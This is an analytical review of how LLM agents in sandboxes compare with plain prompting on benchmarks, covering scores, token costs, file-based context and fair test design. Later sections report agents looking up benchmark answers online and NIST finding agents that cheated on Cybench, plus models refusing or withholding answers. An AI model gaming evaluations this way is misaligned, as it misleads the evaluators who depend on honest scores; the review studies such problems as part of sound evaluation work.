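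Later scores fit the pattern of shrinking gains, but the evidence is weaker. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces figures that OpenAI published in September 2026 for the exam with tools. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, Fable 5 63.8%, Opus 5 63.6% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. The software company Vellum reports that in one comparison, Fable 5.1 led its two predecessors by 3 points without tools, but all three models were within 1.4 points of each other with tools. The three Claude models' exam scores have the same 1.4-point spread. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* puts Fable 5 at 59.0% on the exam without tools. If Vellum's comparison used the same exam, Fable 5.1 would have scored roughly 62% without tools, and tools would have added only about 3 points.

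The choice of model can matter more than the tools. GPT-6 Astra with tools scored lower than Mythos 5 without them.

A model's refusals can also affect its score. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the remaining questions right, close to Anthropic's figure. The refusals would then have lowered its score by about as much as tools raised Mythos 5's.

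Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second on HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions from the exam. The company runs this test without tools.

### A much larger gap on professional PDFs

Fable 5's gains look much larger on GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports strict pass rates of 29.8% without tools, 72.7% in an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools.

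The three figures may not use the same scoring. Under the strict rule, a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and Artificial Analysis counts 1,275 criteria in its version, or about 13 per task. This makes the score very sensitive. If a model met each criterion independently with probability q, it would pass a task with 12.75 criteria with probability

q^12.75

which is about 30% for q = 0.91 and 88% for q = 0.99. A model that misses one criterion in eleven would therefore need to cut its misses to one in a hundred to produce the reported rise. A careful second look at a page, enlarged with a few lines of Python, might do that. But if the higher figures instead give the average share of criteria met, there may have been no improvement at all, since a model at 30% on the strict rule could already be meeting about 91% of them.

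### When the answer is a file

Some tasks can't be done with plain prompting, so there is no result to compare with the sandbox's. For example, a model without a computer can describe a budget or write out its figures, but it can't produce a working spreadsheet.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this with four things an agent made in the sandbox: an interactive map for a three-day trip to Tokyo, a conference poster, an 11-second birthday video and a piano piece in A minor. They describe such results as fundamentally impossible for a model alone. This is true of the video and the audio file, but less true of the map and the poster's original version, because web pages and SVG images are text files that a model could write in a single response. For those two, the computer helps by letting the agent open the result and see whether it works. The researchers concede that the video is simple and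 the music lacks expression, and they don't score any of the four.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product made by a human expert. The products include slide decks, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and video. A task would take a professional seven hours on average.

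A public subset contains five tasks from each occupation, or 220 in all. To grade a model, specialists in the occupation rank two or more products without being told who or what made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, each model made three attempts at every task and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

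Graders judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in 2025, to be at least as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did especially well on layout and on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Gemini and Grok models often failed to provide promised files.

The models ran in different sandboxes. OpenAI's models had web search and a Python tool with extra libraries preinstalled, while Patwardhan and colleagues used Claude through Anthropic's own app to get its file-creation feature. The results therefore compare products as much as models, and some of Claude's advantage in layout could come from the software around it.

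In a further test, GPT-5 produced better files when prompted to check them with the computer it already had. The researchers told it to turn its finished files into images and inspect the layout, and visual checks rose from 15% of cases to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred GPT-5's work five percentage points more often. The researchers also let the agent fetch web pages and had a model choose the best of four attempts, so the new prompt may not account for all of the improvement.

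GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Its prompts contain the full context, and its tasks don't require asking a colleague for missing information or working with a company's proprietary software. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, they performed worse.

GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on the same 220 public tasks, uses language models as judges and turns their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In June 2026, Labellerr put Fable 5 at 1932, Opus 4.8 at 1890, GPT-5.5 at 1769 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1314. On the usual Elo scale, a difference of D points means that the higher-rated model should win a share of

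1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of comparisons. Fable 5 would therefore beat Opus 4.8 about 56% of the time, GPT-5.5 about 72% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 97%. The ratings rank agents against each other. Unlike the original benchmark, they don't say how often an agent matches a professional, and the current version of GDPval-AA may use a different scale.

Workflows across business apps also have no plain-prompting counterpart, because success means that a record has changed or a message has gone out. On AutomationBench, Vellum reports pass rates of 31.4% for Fable 5.1, 26.9% for Opus 5, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.1% for Fable 5. Fable 5 scored zero on tasks where its safeguards intervened, so the gap between its score and Fable 5.1's exaggerates the progress.

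Newer models are still improving at such work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. But success on benchmarks doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI gave six models, including the two in the title, tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

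Researchers also disagree about which work to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for covering fields chosen by economic size or from a government list of occupations. They say many tasks in those fields don't justify the price of the best models. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. They have an interest in this argument because they are promoting a competing benchmark. Their selection makes sense for tracking the most expensive models, but an office manager deciding whether to give an agent ordinary paperwork would learn more from GDPval's broader range.

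## Keeping documents and notes in files instead of the prompt

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the sandbox saved the most tokens on long documents. Text in the prompt takes up space in the context window in every call, but text on disk uses no tokens until a command prints it.

### Searching the competition reports

The trajectory on industry reports from the first section shows how an agent finds what it needs in files. The reports concerned competition policy, and the published snippets cover four turns:

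- In turn 5 it listed the folder. One file had 146,781 bytes, very roughly 37,000 tokens, and another had 29,048.
- In turn 8 it searched for "infringement" with `grep`, a program that prints every line containing a given string. The matches included lines 26 and 252.
- In turn 9 it printed lines 240 to 280, around the later match, and found a sentence about 12 infringement notices.
- In turn 15 it wrote a script to split the text into sentences and pair infringements with industries.

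The script identifies an industry by taking the words before "industry". It would find "the telecommunications industry" but miss a sentence about notices sent to two electricity retailers. The snippets end with the script, so they don't show whether the model noticed this limitation.

### What a search can't find

`grep` matches characters, so an agent that searches a lease for "cancel" will miss a clause that says "terminate". The usual alternative converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the passages closest to the question. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) compared the two methods in a stress test, with questions deliberately reworded to avoid the collection's vocabulary. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the relevant material reached the model, word search averaged about 0.33 and search by meaning 0.60. Searches probably fail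 less often on ordinary questions.

`grep` also doesn't rank its results. *GrepSeek* (2026) describes a case in which the right passage came late in the output because the matches appeared in file order. If the harness cuts off long output, such a passage may never reach the model.

Even so, word search often does better. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results went straight into the model's context, `grep` beat search by meaning in all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. The researchers had already extracted dates and events into separate records, which probably made exact search easier.

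An agent can also try other words after a failed search, and its training may help it choose them. *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a professional gamer, with clues that included a game released in 2020 and a company founder married to a parenting expert. The agent first searched for "Riot Games" or "Brandon Beck", neither of which appears in the clues. The model must have guessed Beck's name from its training, since it was already in the search string, although the paper describes the agent as discovering him through this search. The model would not have such knowledge of a company's private files.

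Search also gets harder as the collection grows. In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent novels as plain text files and asked questions that each concerned one book. On open questions in English, it scored 0.74 with one book, 0.66 with five and 0.26 with 20. Adding an index that briefly described each part of a book made no measurable difference with one book, but raised the score with 20 books to 0.46. An index is therefore worth considering for a large archive.

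### The same harness with documents in the prompt or in files

In Cheng and colleagues' main comparison, the sandbox both gives the model tools and moves the documents out of the prompt. To isolate the effect of moving the documents, they ran the sandbox agent on the same long-document questions with the documents in the prompt and with them in files. The table shows both sets of scores and the plain-prompting scores from the main experiment, all as percentages.

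| Model | Plain prompting | Sandbox, documents in prompt | Sandbox, documents in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.5 | 11.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 16.8 | 63.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 24.6 | 30.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Average | 47.6 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

Moving documents from the prompt to files raises the average from 35.6 to 49.6, which Cheng and colleagues consider a substantial gain, but nearly all of the rise comes from Claude and DeepSeek. The other five models average 44.1 with documents in the prompt and 44.3 with files.

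Claude scored 60.5% with the documents in its prompt and no sandbox, so something about the sandbox run must have caused the drop to 11.9%. One possible cause is the trajectory cap of 131,072 tokens. The documents leave only about 31,000 of those tokens for reasoning, commands and output, whereas without the sandbox Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens after reading the documents. A model that reasons at length could therefore run out of tokens in the sandbox before it saved an answer.

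GPT-5's score didn't drop, so the cap can't be the whole explanation unless GPT-5 used far fewer tokens. The harness may also have contributed. It takes the answer from a file, so a model that has all the text in its prompt and replies directly would get no credit. Counting the runs without an answer file and repeating the test with a higher cap would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the 14-point difference is weak evidence for using files. The average gain over plain prompting, 2.0 points, is a better guide to what a user would notice.

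MiniMax and both Qwen models did best with a sandbox and the documents in the prompt. Moving the documents into files lowered Qwen3-Coder's score by 6.6 points, while the drops for MiniMax and Qwen3-4B were small for a test of 100 questions. A model that searches poorly can miss a passage that it would have read in the prompt.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, also compared putting the input in a file with putting it in the prompt, using two programming agents. On OOLONG, a benchmark with inputs of about 131,000 tokens, moving the input to a file raised Claude Code's score from 40.2% to 48.0% and cut its cost from $3.43 to $0.98 per task. OpenCode, an open-source agent, rose from 32% to 52% with GPT-5 but fell from 36% to 24% with a large version of Qwen3-Coder. There were only 50 tasks, so the smaller of these changes could be due to chance. On questions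 about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, which were too long to fit in any of the models' prompts, Claude Code's score rose from zero to 84%.

The results of Cao and colleagues also depend on the length of the text and the kind of question. On LongBench, where documents average 188,000 tokens, Codex scored 61.5% with the text in files, and GPT-5 scored 61.0% with the text in its prompt. On a version of OOLONG that averages 536,000 tokens, Codex scored 71.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.2%. GPT-5 had to read the longer inputs in overlapping windows of 200,000 tokens and then combine its partial answers, which may explain part of the gap.

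Moving text into files can also lower an agent's accuracy. Sen and colleagues compared returning search results directly with having the harness write them to a file that the agent had to open. With `grep`, the accuracy of Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the results went to a file. Short results are probably better left in the context, since a file adds a step and saves few tokens.

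### Up to eight times fewer tokens

Cheng and colleagues report that putting long documents in files instead of the prompt reduces token use by up to a factor of eight. The table shows average tokens per question, in thousands.

| Model | Plain prompting | Sandbox with files | Reduction | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.3 | 25.4 | 3.6 times | +3.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 88.4 | 13.6 | 6.5 times | +6.2 |
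| Kimi K2 | 91.8 | 21.7 | 4.2 times | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 102.9 | 12.9 | 8.0 times | −0.7 |

Qwen3-Coder saved the most tokens but answered only 24% of the questions correctly. MiniMax's results are better evidence for the method, because it used far fewer tokens and also scored higher.

These figures appear to be transcript lengths. For plain prompting, which makes a single call, the cumulative count is the same, but for the sandbox agent it is higher. If a transcript of T tokens starts with a prompt of p tokens and grows evenly over n turns, the agent reads

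np + (T − p)(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. The following is an estimate for Qwen3-Coder. Its transcript averages 12,900 tokens, and it took 9.5 turns on average across all kinds of task. Assuming a prompt of 2,000 tokens, including the descriptions of the tools, the formula gives about 65,000. With roughly 4,000 tokens of output, the total is about 70,000, compared with 102,900 for plain prompting. The saving in cumulative tokens would then be about 1.5 times.

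This estimate is sensitive to the number of turns. The saving would disappear if a transcript of the same length were spread over 14 turns, and the trajectory about competition reports had at least 15.

The sandbox compares better on price than on cumulative tokens, because most of the reread text comes from the provider's cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the sandbox input in this example costs the same as 17,000 uncached tokens, about a sixth of the cost of a 100,000-token prompt. The eightfold figure is roughly right for the price of a single question, but much too high for cumulative tokens.

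Caching the prompt also saves money when someone has many questions about the same documents. If the documents are at the start of every prompt and stay in the cache, ten questions cost about as much as 190,000 ordinary input tokens. Ten separate sandbox runs from the example would cost the equivalent of about 171,000, so keeping the documents in files would save only 10%.

Cao and colleagues report costs in dollars, which include the rereading. On LongBench, Codex with files scored almost the same as GPT-5 with the text in its prompt, and cost $0.13 per question instead of $0.43. However, the overlapping windows made GPT-5's runs more expensive than a single reading. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent must find answers among 100,000 web documents, Codex got 88.5% right at $0.70 per question. A simple system that retrieved ten documents and answered once got 65.0% right at $0.11 per question.

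### Holding the input as a variable

A search is of little use when every line matters. To find out how many of 3,000 customer comments are complaints, an agent has to understand each comment, and no list of keywords will catch them all. Zhang and colleagues designed Recursive Language Models for such cases. A run works as follows:

1. The harness starts a Python session and stores the whole input in a variable. It tells the main model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access it.
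2. The model writes code to inspect the variable, for example to print the first lines or split the text into parts.
3. The code can call a language model on any part, inside a loop, and save the replies in other variables.
4. The harness adds the code and a shortened version of its printed output to the main model's history.
5. The run ends when the model provides an answer, which can itself be the contents of a variable.

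A program could send the customer comments to a smaller model in batches of 100 and add up the labels it returns. After 30 calls, the main model receives only the total.

In OOLONG, the model must sort the entries in a long list by meaning and then count or compare the groups. OOLONG-Pairs, which uses inputs of 32,000 tokens, asks for all pairs of entries that satisfy a condition, so it requires far more comparisons. The third benchmark uses BrowseComp-Plus questions with 1,000 documents each. GPT-5 is the main model throughout the table, and GPT-5 mini handles the sub-calls in the recursive systems.

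| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | OOLONG (%) | OOLONG-Pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Variable without sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Variable with sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Sub-calls nested up to three deep | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Keeping the text in a variable was enough on BrowseComp-Plus, where an ordinary agent with a file did just as well. Sub-calls mattered more on OOLONG. Without them, the system scored below plain prompting, and Zhang and colleagues saw the Qwen3-Coder version fall back on keyword rules. The system clearly beat OpenCode with a file only on OOLONG-Pairs, a set of just 20 questions that Zhang and colleagues created themselves.

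On OOLONG, a run with sub-calls cost $0.43 on average, three times as much as plain prompting. The cost varied widely because the model sometimes had trouble finding an answer and kept going. Without a warning in its prompt, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. Its code also contained more errors than GPT-5's, and its OOLONG score fell from 48% with one level of sub-calls to 26% with two.

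Cao and colleagues tested the same method on their longer version of OOLONG, where it scored 64.4% at $0.92 per question. Codex with plain files scored 71.8% at $0.19 per question. The two research teams used different questions, and each found its own approach better, so it is still unclear which one to choose.

Zhang and colleagues made their sub-calls one after another, which was slow. A version described in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) can make many at once. It also cuts off printed output at 20,000 characters per block of code and tells the model to pass longer text to sub-calls instead of printing it.

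### A log of everything the agent has done

An agent's own history can also outgrow the context window, and context compaction may drop a detail the agent needs 200 turns later. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the full history in a text file. After each action, the harness adds the action, the agent's plan, the score and the resulting state. The agent searches this log with `grep` or Python.

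They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the rules by playing. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores

min((h/a)², 1.15)

for that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Each game allowed 500 actions.

The baseline was the same programming agent without the log. It saw the current grid in its prompt and could save its own notes and scripts. With GPT-5.5, the log raised the average score over five runs from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the gain ranged from 15.7 to 21.0 points. The two conditions also differ in where the agent finds the current grid, but this doesn't explain the gain, because the baseline agent's score rose by only 3 points when it fetched the grid with a tool.

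Fox and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.5 could do with the log:

| Tools | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1 |
| Reading and `grep` | 27.2 |
| Reading, `grep` and Python | 38.3 |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2 |
| All tools, but no log | 24.0 |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one without the log. Most of the gain came when the agent had Python, which let it compare hundreds of grids or replay old moves to test a theory about the rules. In one game, the log exceeded 320,000 lines, far too many to read in full.

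The log also largely replaced the agent's own notes. When the researchers deleted the agent's saved files after every call, the score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7% with the log, but from 24.0% to 19.9% without it. With the log, the agent doesn't have to guess what will matter later, as it does when it takes notes.

The log's benefit depended on the game. In m0r0, a maze in which the agent moves two blocks at once, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. Both versions did well in games where the current grid showed nearly everything the agent needed. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, the log made a modest difference in the first attempt. After five attempts at the same dungeon, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

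PRO-LONG came close to more elaborate systems at a lower price. WorldModeler, which instructs the agent to build a simulator of each game, scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Fox and colleagues weight these tokens by price, counting cached input at a tenth of the uncached price, so the 46.4 million input tokens that a game took on average cost only as much as 7.1 million uncached ones. When they triggered compaction at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, input fell to 24.3 million, but the cost hardly changed because a smaller share came from the cache. The score didn't fall, since the agent could still look up anything the summary had dropped.

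A game log is unusually easy to search because the harness labels every entry the same way. One line of code can find each change in the score. In a client project, the equivalent record would be a mixture of emails, meeting notes and drafts that describe the same decision in different words. A complete log would still preserve the details, but the agent would again have to know which words to search for.

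## What a fair comparison needs

A sandbox run differs from a plain prompt in more than access to a computer. It usually involves more text, starts from different instructions, may have internet access, and can fail because a machine runs out of memory. Any of these differences can change the score, as can chance. LLM-in-Sandbox is a good test case because it includes enough detail to check most of these points.

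### Several plain attempts for the cost of one run

A model that writes more may score higher even without a computer. If a sandbox run uses four times as many tokens as a plain answer, the fair rival is four plain attempts and a way to choose among them. Dividing the average token counts that Cheng and colleagues measured gives the number of plain attempts that would use as many tokens as one sandbox run:

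| Kind of task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniMax-M2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Physics | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Chemistry | 6.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Biomedicine | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Instruction following | 6.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

In mathematics, three of the four models used about as many tokens in the sandbox as in a single plain attempt, or fewer, so longer transcripts can't explain their gains of 4 to 8 points. Qwen3-Coder gained 15.5 points, but it could have made four plain attempts with the tokens it used in the sandbox. In chemistry, DeepSeek could have made six plain attempts with its sandbox tokens, and the sandbox raised its score by only 1.1 points. Counting cumulative tokens, the sandbox budget would cover even more plain attempts.

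*Think More or Read More?* (2026) tested two small models without tools on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They scored 88.9% and 81.5% with one long line of reasoning, and 93.7% and 91.4% when several copies of the model exchanged messages before answering. Majority voting, the simplest way to choose among attempts, takes the most common answer. At equal token use, voting over independent attempts came within 0.7 points of these exchanges in all six settings of one test.

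Voting also suits the AIME, where every answer is a whole number. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) found that ordinary voting already reached high accuracy on AIME 2025 with a budget of one million tokens. Cheng and colleagues could test voting on their own results without new model calls, because each model had already attempted every problem 16 times. They could take the most common answer among four of Qwen3-Coder's plain attempts to see how much of its gain voting can match.

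Voting doesn't work for the three sentences about medieval history, because every draft is different. A model would have to pick the best draft, and the tokens it uses to choose should count toward the budget too.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain web agent with agents that also had one of three systems for storing and reusing workflows, scripts or lessons from earlier tasks. The plain agent could take 15 steps per task and the others 10, but it still usually used no more tokens than they did. On 655 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent succeeded 44.8% of the time with 74,000 tokens per task, while the others succeeded 39.3% to 41.0% of the time with 83,000 to 107,000. The plain agent also had the highest average success rate with the two other models. However, it had a filter that removed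 duplicate text from web pages, so the extra steps may not account for its whole lead.

Giving agents the same step limit only roughly equalizes their token use. For a closer match, *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) had the plain agent spend extra tokens checking its own work and used separate tasks to choose its limits. The plain agent's token use was then within 5% of the rival method's on most benchmarks. On one benchmark without a token budget, the plain agent used 17% more.

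Some providers make it impossible to match token use exactly. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash received a budget of 10,000 thinking tokens but, by one estimate, used only about 1,270. The study therefore matched the requested budgets instead of actual use. Its results also show that testing at a single budget can mislead. With 100 tokens, a chain of agents answered 46.2% of questions correctly and a single agent 33.3%. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1% to 50.7%.

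### Different instructions

In LLM-in-Sandbox, Cheng and colleagues require answers to come from code and ban lines such as `answer = "A"`. This rule is hard to follow on multiple-choice medical questions. A model that already recognises the disease can only break the rule or write a script that gives each option a made-up score.

This may have lowered the biomedicine scores of GPT-5 and Kimi K2, but testing that inference would require a run with different instructions. The researchers also adjusted the instructions slightly for each subject, so the wording for biomedicine may have been less strict.

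Instructions can also raise scores. Advice to check every constraint might help a model even if it has to count characters without a script. If only the sandbox prompt includes such advice, part of the apparent gain from the computer comes from the prompt's wording.

The instructions given to an agent can have a large effect on its results. In Jang and colleagues' test of personal assistants, GPT-5.5 did much worse with a shell than without one until the researchers added a short instruction on when to use it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. In one of the benchmarks, AssistantBench, agents have to find information on the web and are instructed not to guess. With that instruction, some models, including Claude Opus 4.1,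 withheld correct answers because of uncertainty about whether the evidence was sufficient.

A fair test should include a sandbox run with neutral instructions that allow the model to answer directly. *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) included an ordinary agent, an agent with code, plain prompting and voting as separate baselines. Another useful control is the same agent with its tools switched off. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) used this control on tasks with images, along with a model that reasoned only in text. Access to tools didn't consistently help the agents solve more problems or use fewer tokens. Image tools differ from a shell, so this result is weak evidence about sandboxes, but the same design would work for testing them.

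### Answers on the internet

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their logs for agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online, and found eight cases on AssistantBench. The agents found the answers on HuggingFace, a website that hosts datasets, or in research papers on arXiv, but didn't always use them. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued without the answer, and in another, GPT-4.1 decided to solve the task itself.

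The search found only eight cases in thousands of runs, but it may have missed some. The researchers checked samples of the automatic findings by hand for false alarms but didn't measure how many cases the search missed.

While analyzing the logs, the researchers also found a leak that didn't involve the internet. The official agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test questions among the worked examples in its prompt. They discarded the results of their runs with this agent, which had cost about $1,000.

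*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on six sets of medical questions, including MedXpertQA, which Cheng and colleagues used for biomedicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, a web-research agent, with and without search. Another model then checked whether the pages the agent opened contained both the question and the correct answer.

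| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online (%) | Score without search (%) | Score with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 149 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |

The third column gives an upper limit on how much of each gain the detected leaks can explain. On MedXpertQA, the agent found leaked answers to 23 questions. Even if it would have got all 23 wrong without search, they account for less than one point of its 12-point gain. On MedMCQA, leaked answers could account for the whole gain. Compared with human judgements on Medbullets, the detector missed about one leak in six, so the true limits are somewhat higher.

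A high leak rate doesn't necessarily change the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the answers to 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score was only two points higher with search (99%) than without it (97%), because it could already answer nearly all the questions.

*Search-Time Data Contamination*, a 2025 Scale AI study, found answer datasets on HuggingFace for about 3% of questions in three general benchmarks. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, which is less than half a point over a whole benchmark. Exam-preparation sites and forums also publish questions with their answers, so blocking HuggingFace alone isn't enough.

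Cheng and colleagues reworded the problems and read a sample of trajectories, but these precautions have limits. Rewording makes an exact search less likely to succeed, but the plain prompt has to use the same new wording, or the two conditions will have different questions. Reading a sample can miss a rare problem. If 1% of runs contain a copied answer, someone who reads 50 runs has a 61% chance of finding no copied answers. They would need to read about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

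Turning off the network prevents an agent from looking up benchmark answers, but it also stops the agent from installing software. It is better to provide local copies of common packages or allow connections only to package servers. The list of allowed sites has to suit the benchmark. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers in the MedQA sample, but Wang and colleagues report a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

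Evaluators can also review every transcript with a language model. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends such tools because spot checks can miss infrequent cheating. It also encourages evaluators to describe their review methods when they publish results. NIST's reviewers found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of security tasks.

### Memory, time limits and broken machines

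A sandbox run can fail because its container runs out of memory, which can't happen with a plain prompt. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in early 2026, measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by running the same Claude model and harness under six processor and memory settings. The strictest setting gave each container exactly what the benchmark recommends and killed it if it used more. The most generous had no limit.

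With the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance reduced this to 2.1%, but any change in the success rate was within the noise, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit lowered the error rate to 0.5% and raised the success rate to almost 4 points above its level with the tripled allowance, and 6 points above its level with the strictest limits.

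The larger gain came when extra memory let models use different methods. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages. Under tight memory limits, the container ran out of memory during the installation, before the model had started writing its solution. Other models avoided the problem by writing the mathematics with Python's standard library. A low memory limit favours models that happen to use lighter methods.

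The effect of extra memory depends on the task. On SWE-bench, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.54 points. The effect may be smaller for short questions, since the containers that Cheng and colleagues used needed little memory. Office agents that open large spreadsheets or convert documents could need much more.

Anthropic recommends setting two separate memory levels for each container, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, with enough room between them for brief peaks. It also advises scepticism about score differences below three points unless the setups are documented and match. Its engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy times, but they didn't measure this formally.

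Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same approach for version 4.0, in August 2026. They gave every task a limit of eight hours, and with that limit the strongest models rarely or never ran out of time. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of those because their solutions were public.

Faulty tasks can affect scores even more than memory does. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' ranking. A comparison with plain prompting is more vulnerable to defects than a ranking of agents is, because a broken installation lowers only the sandbox score, while a bad question or grader affects both conditions.

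The model itself can also change. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI replaced its version of DeepSeek R1 with another under the same name. They also warn that some agents fail silently when a provider limits their requests, and the benchmark then counts the failure as a wrong answer. Evaluators can reduce these problems by alternating sandbox and plain runs over the same days and repeating runs that fail for technical reasons.

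### Differences that chance can produce

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 300 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.9 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a measured gain of 5 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 13.

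Cheng and colleagues used 300 questions for instruction following. By this standard, Kimi K2's gain of 3.7 points, Qwen3-Coder's gain of 5.6 and Qwen3-4B's loss of 4.7 could be due to chance. GPT-5's gain of 7.0 is borderline. The gains for Claude and DeepSeek and the loss for MiniMax all exceed 11 points, too much to attribute to chance. About two of the experiment's 42 comparisons would pass the usual 5% significance test even if the sandbox had no effect.

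This calculation is too cautious when both conditions use the same questions, because a question that is hard without a computer is often hard with one too. Pairing the results question by question removes much of this shared variation. Let b be the number of questions that the model solves only with the sandbox, and c the number it solves only without it. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

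√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

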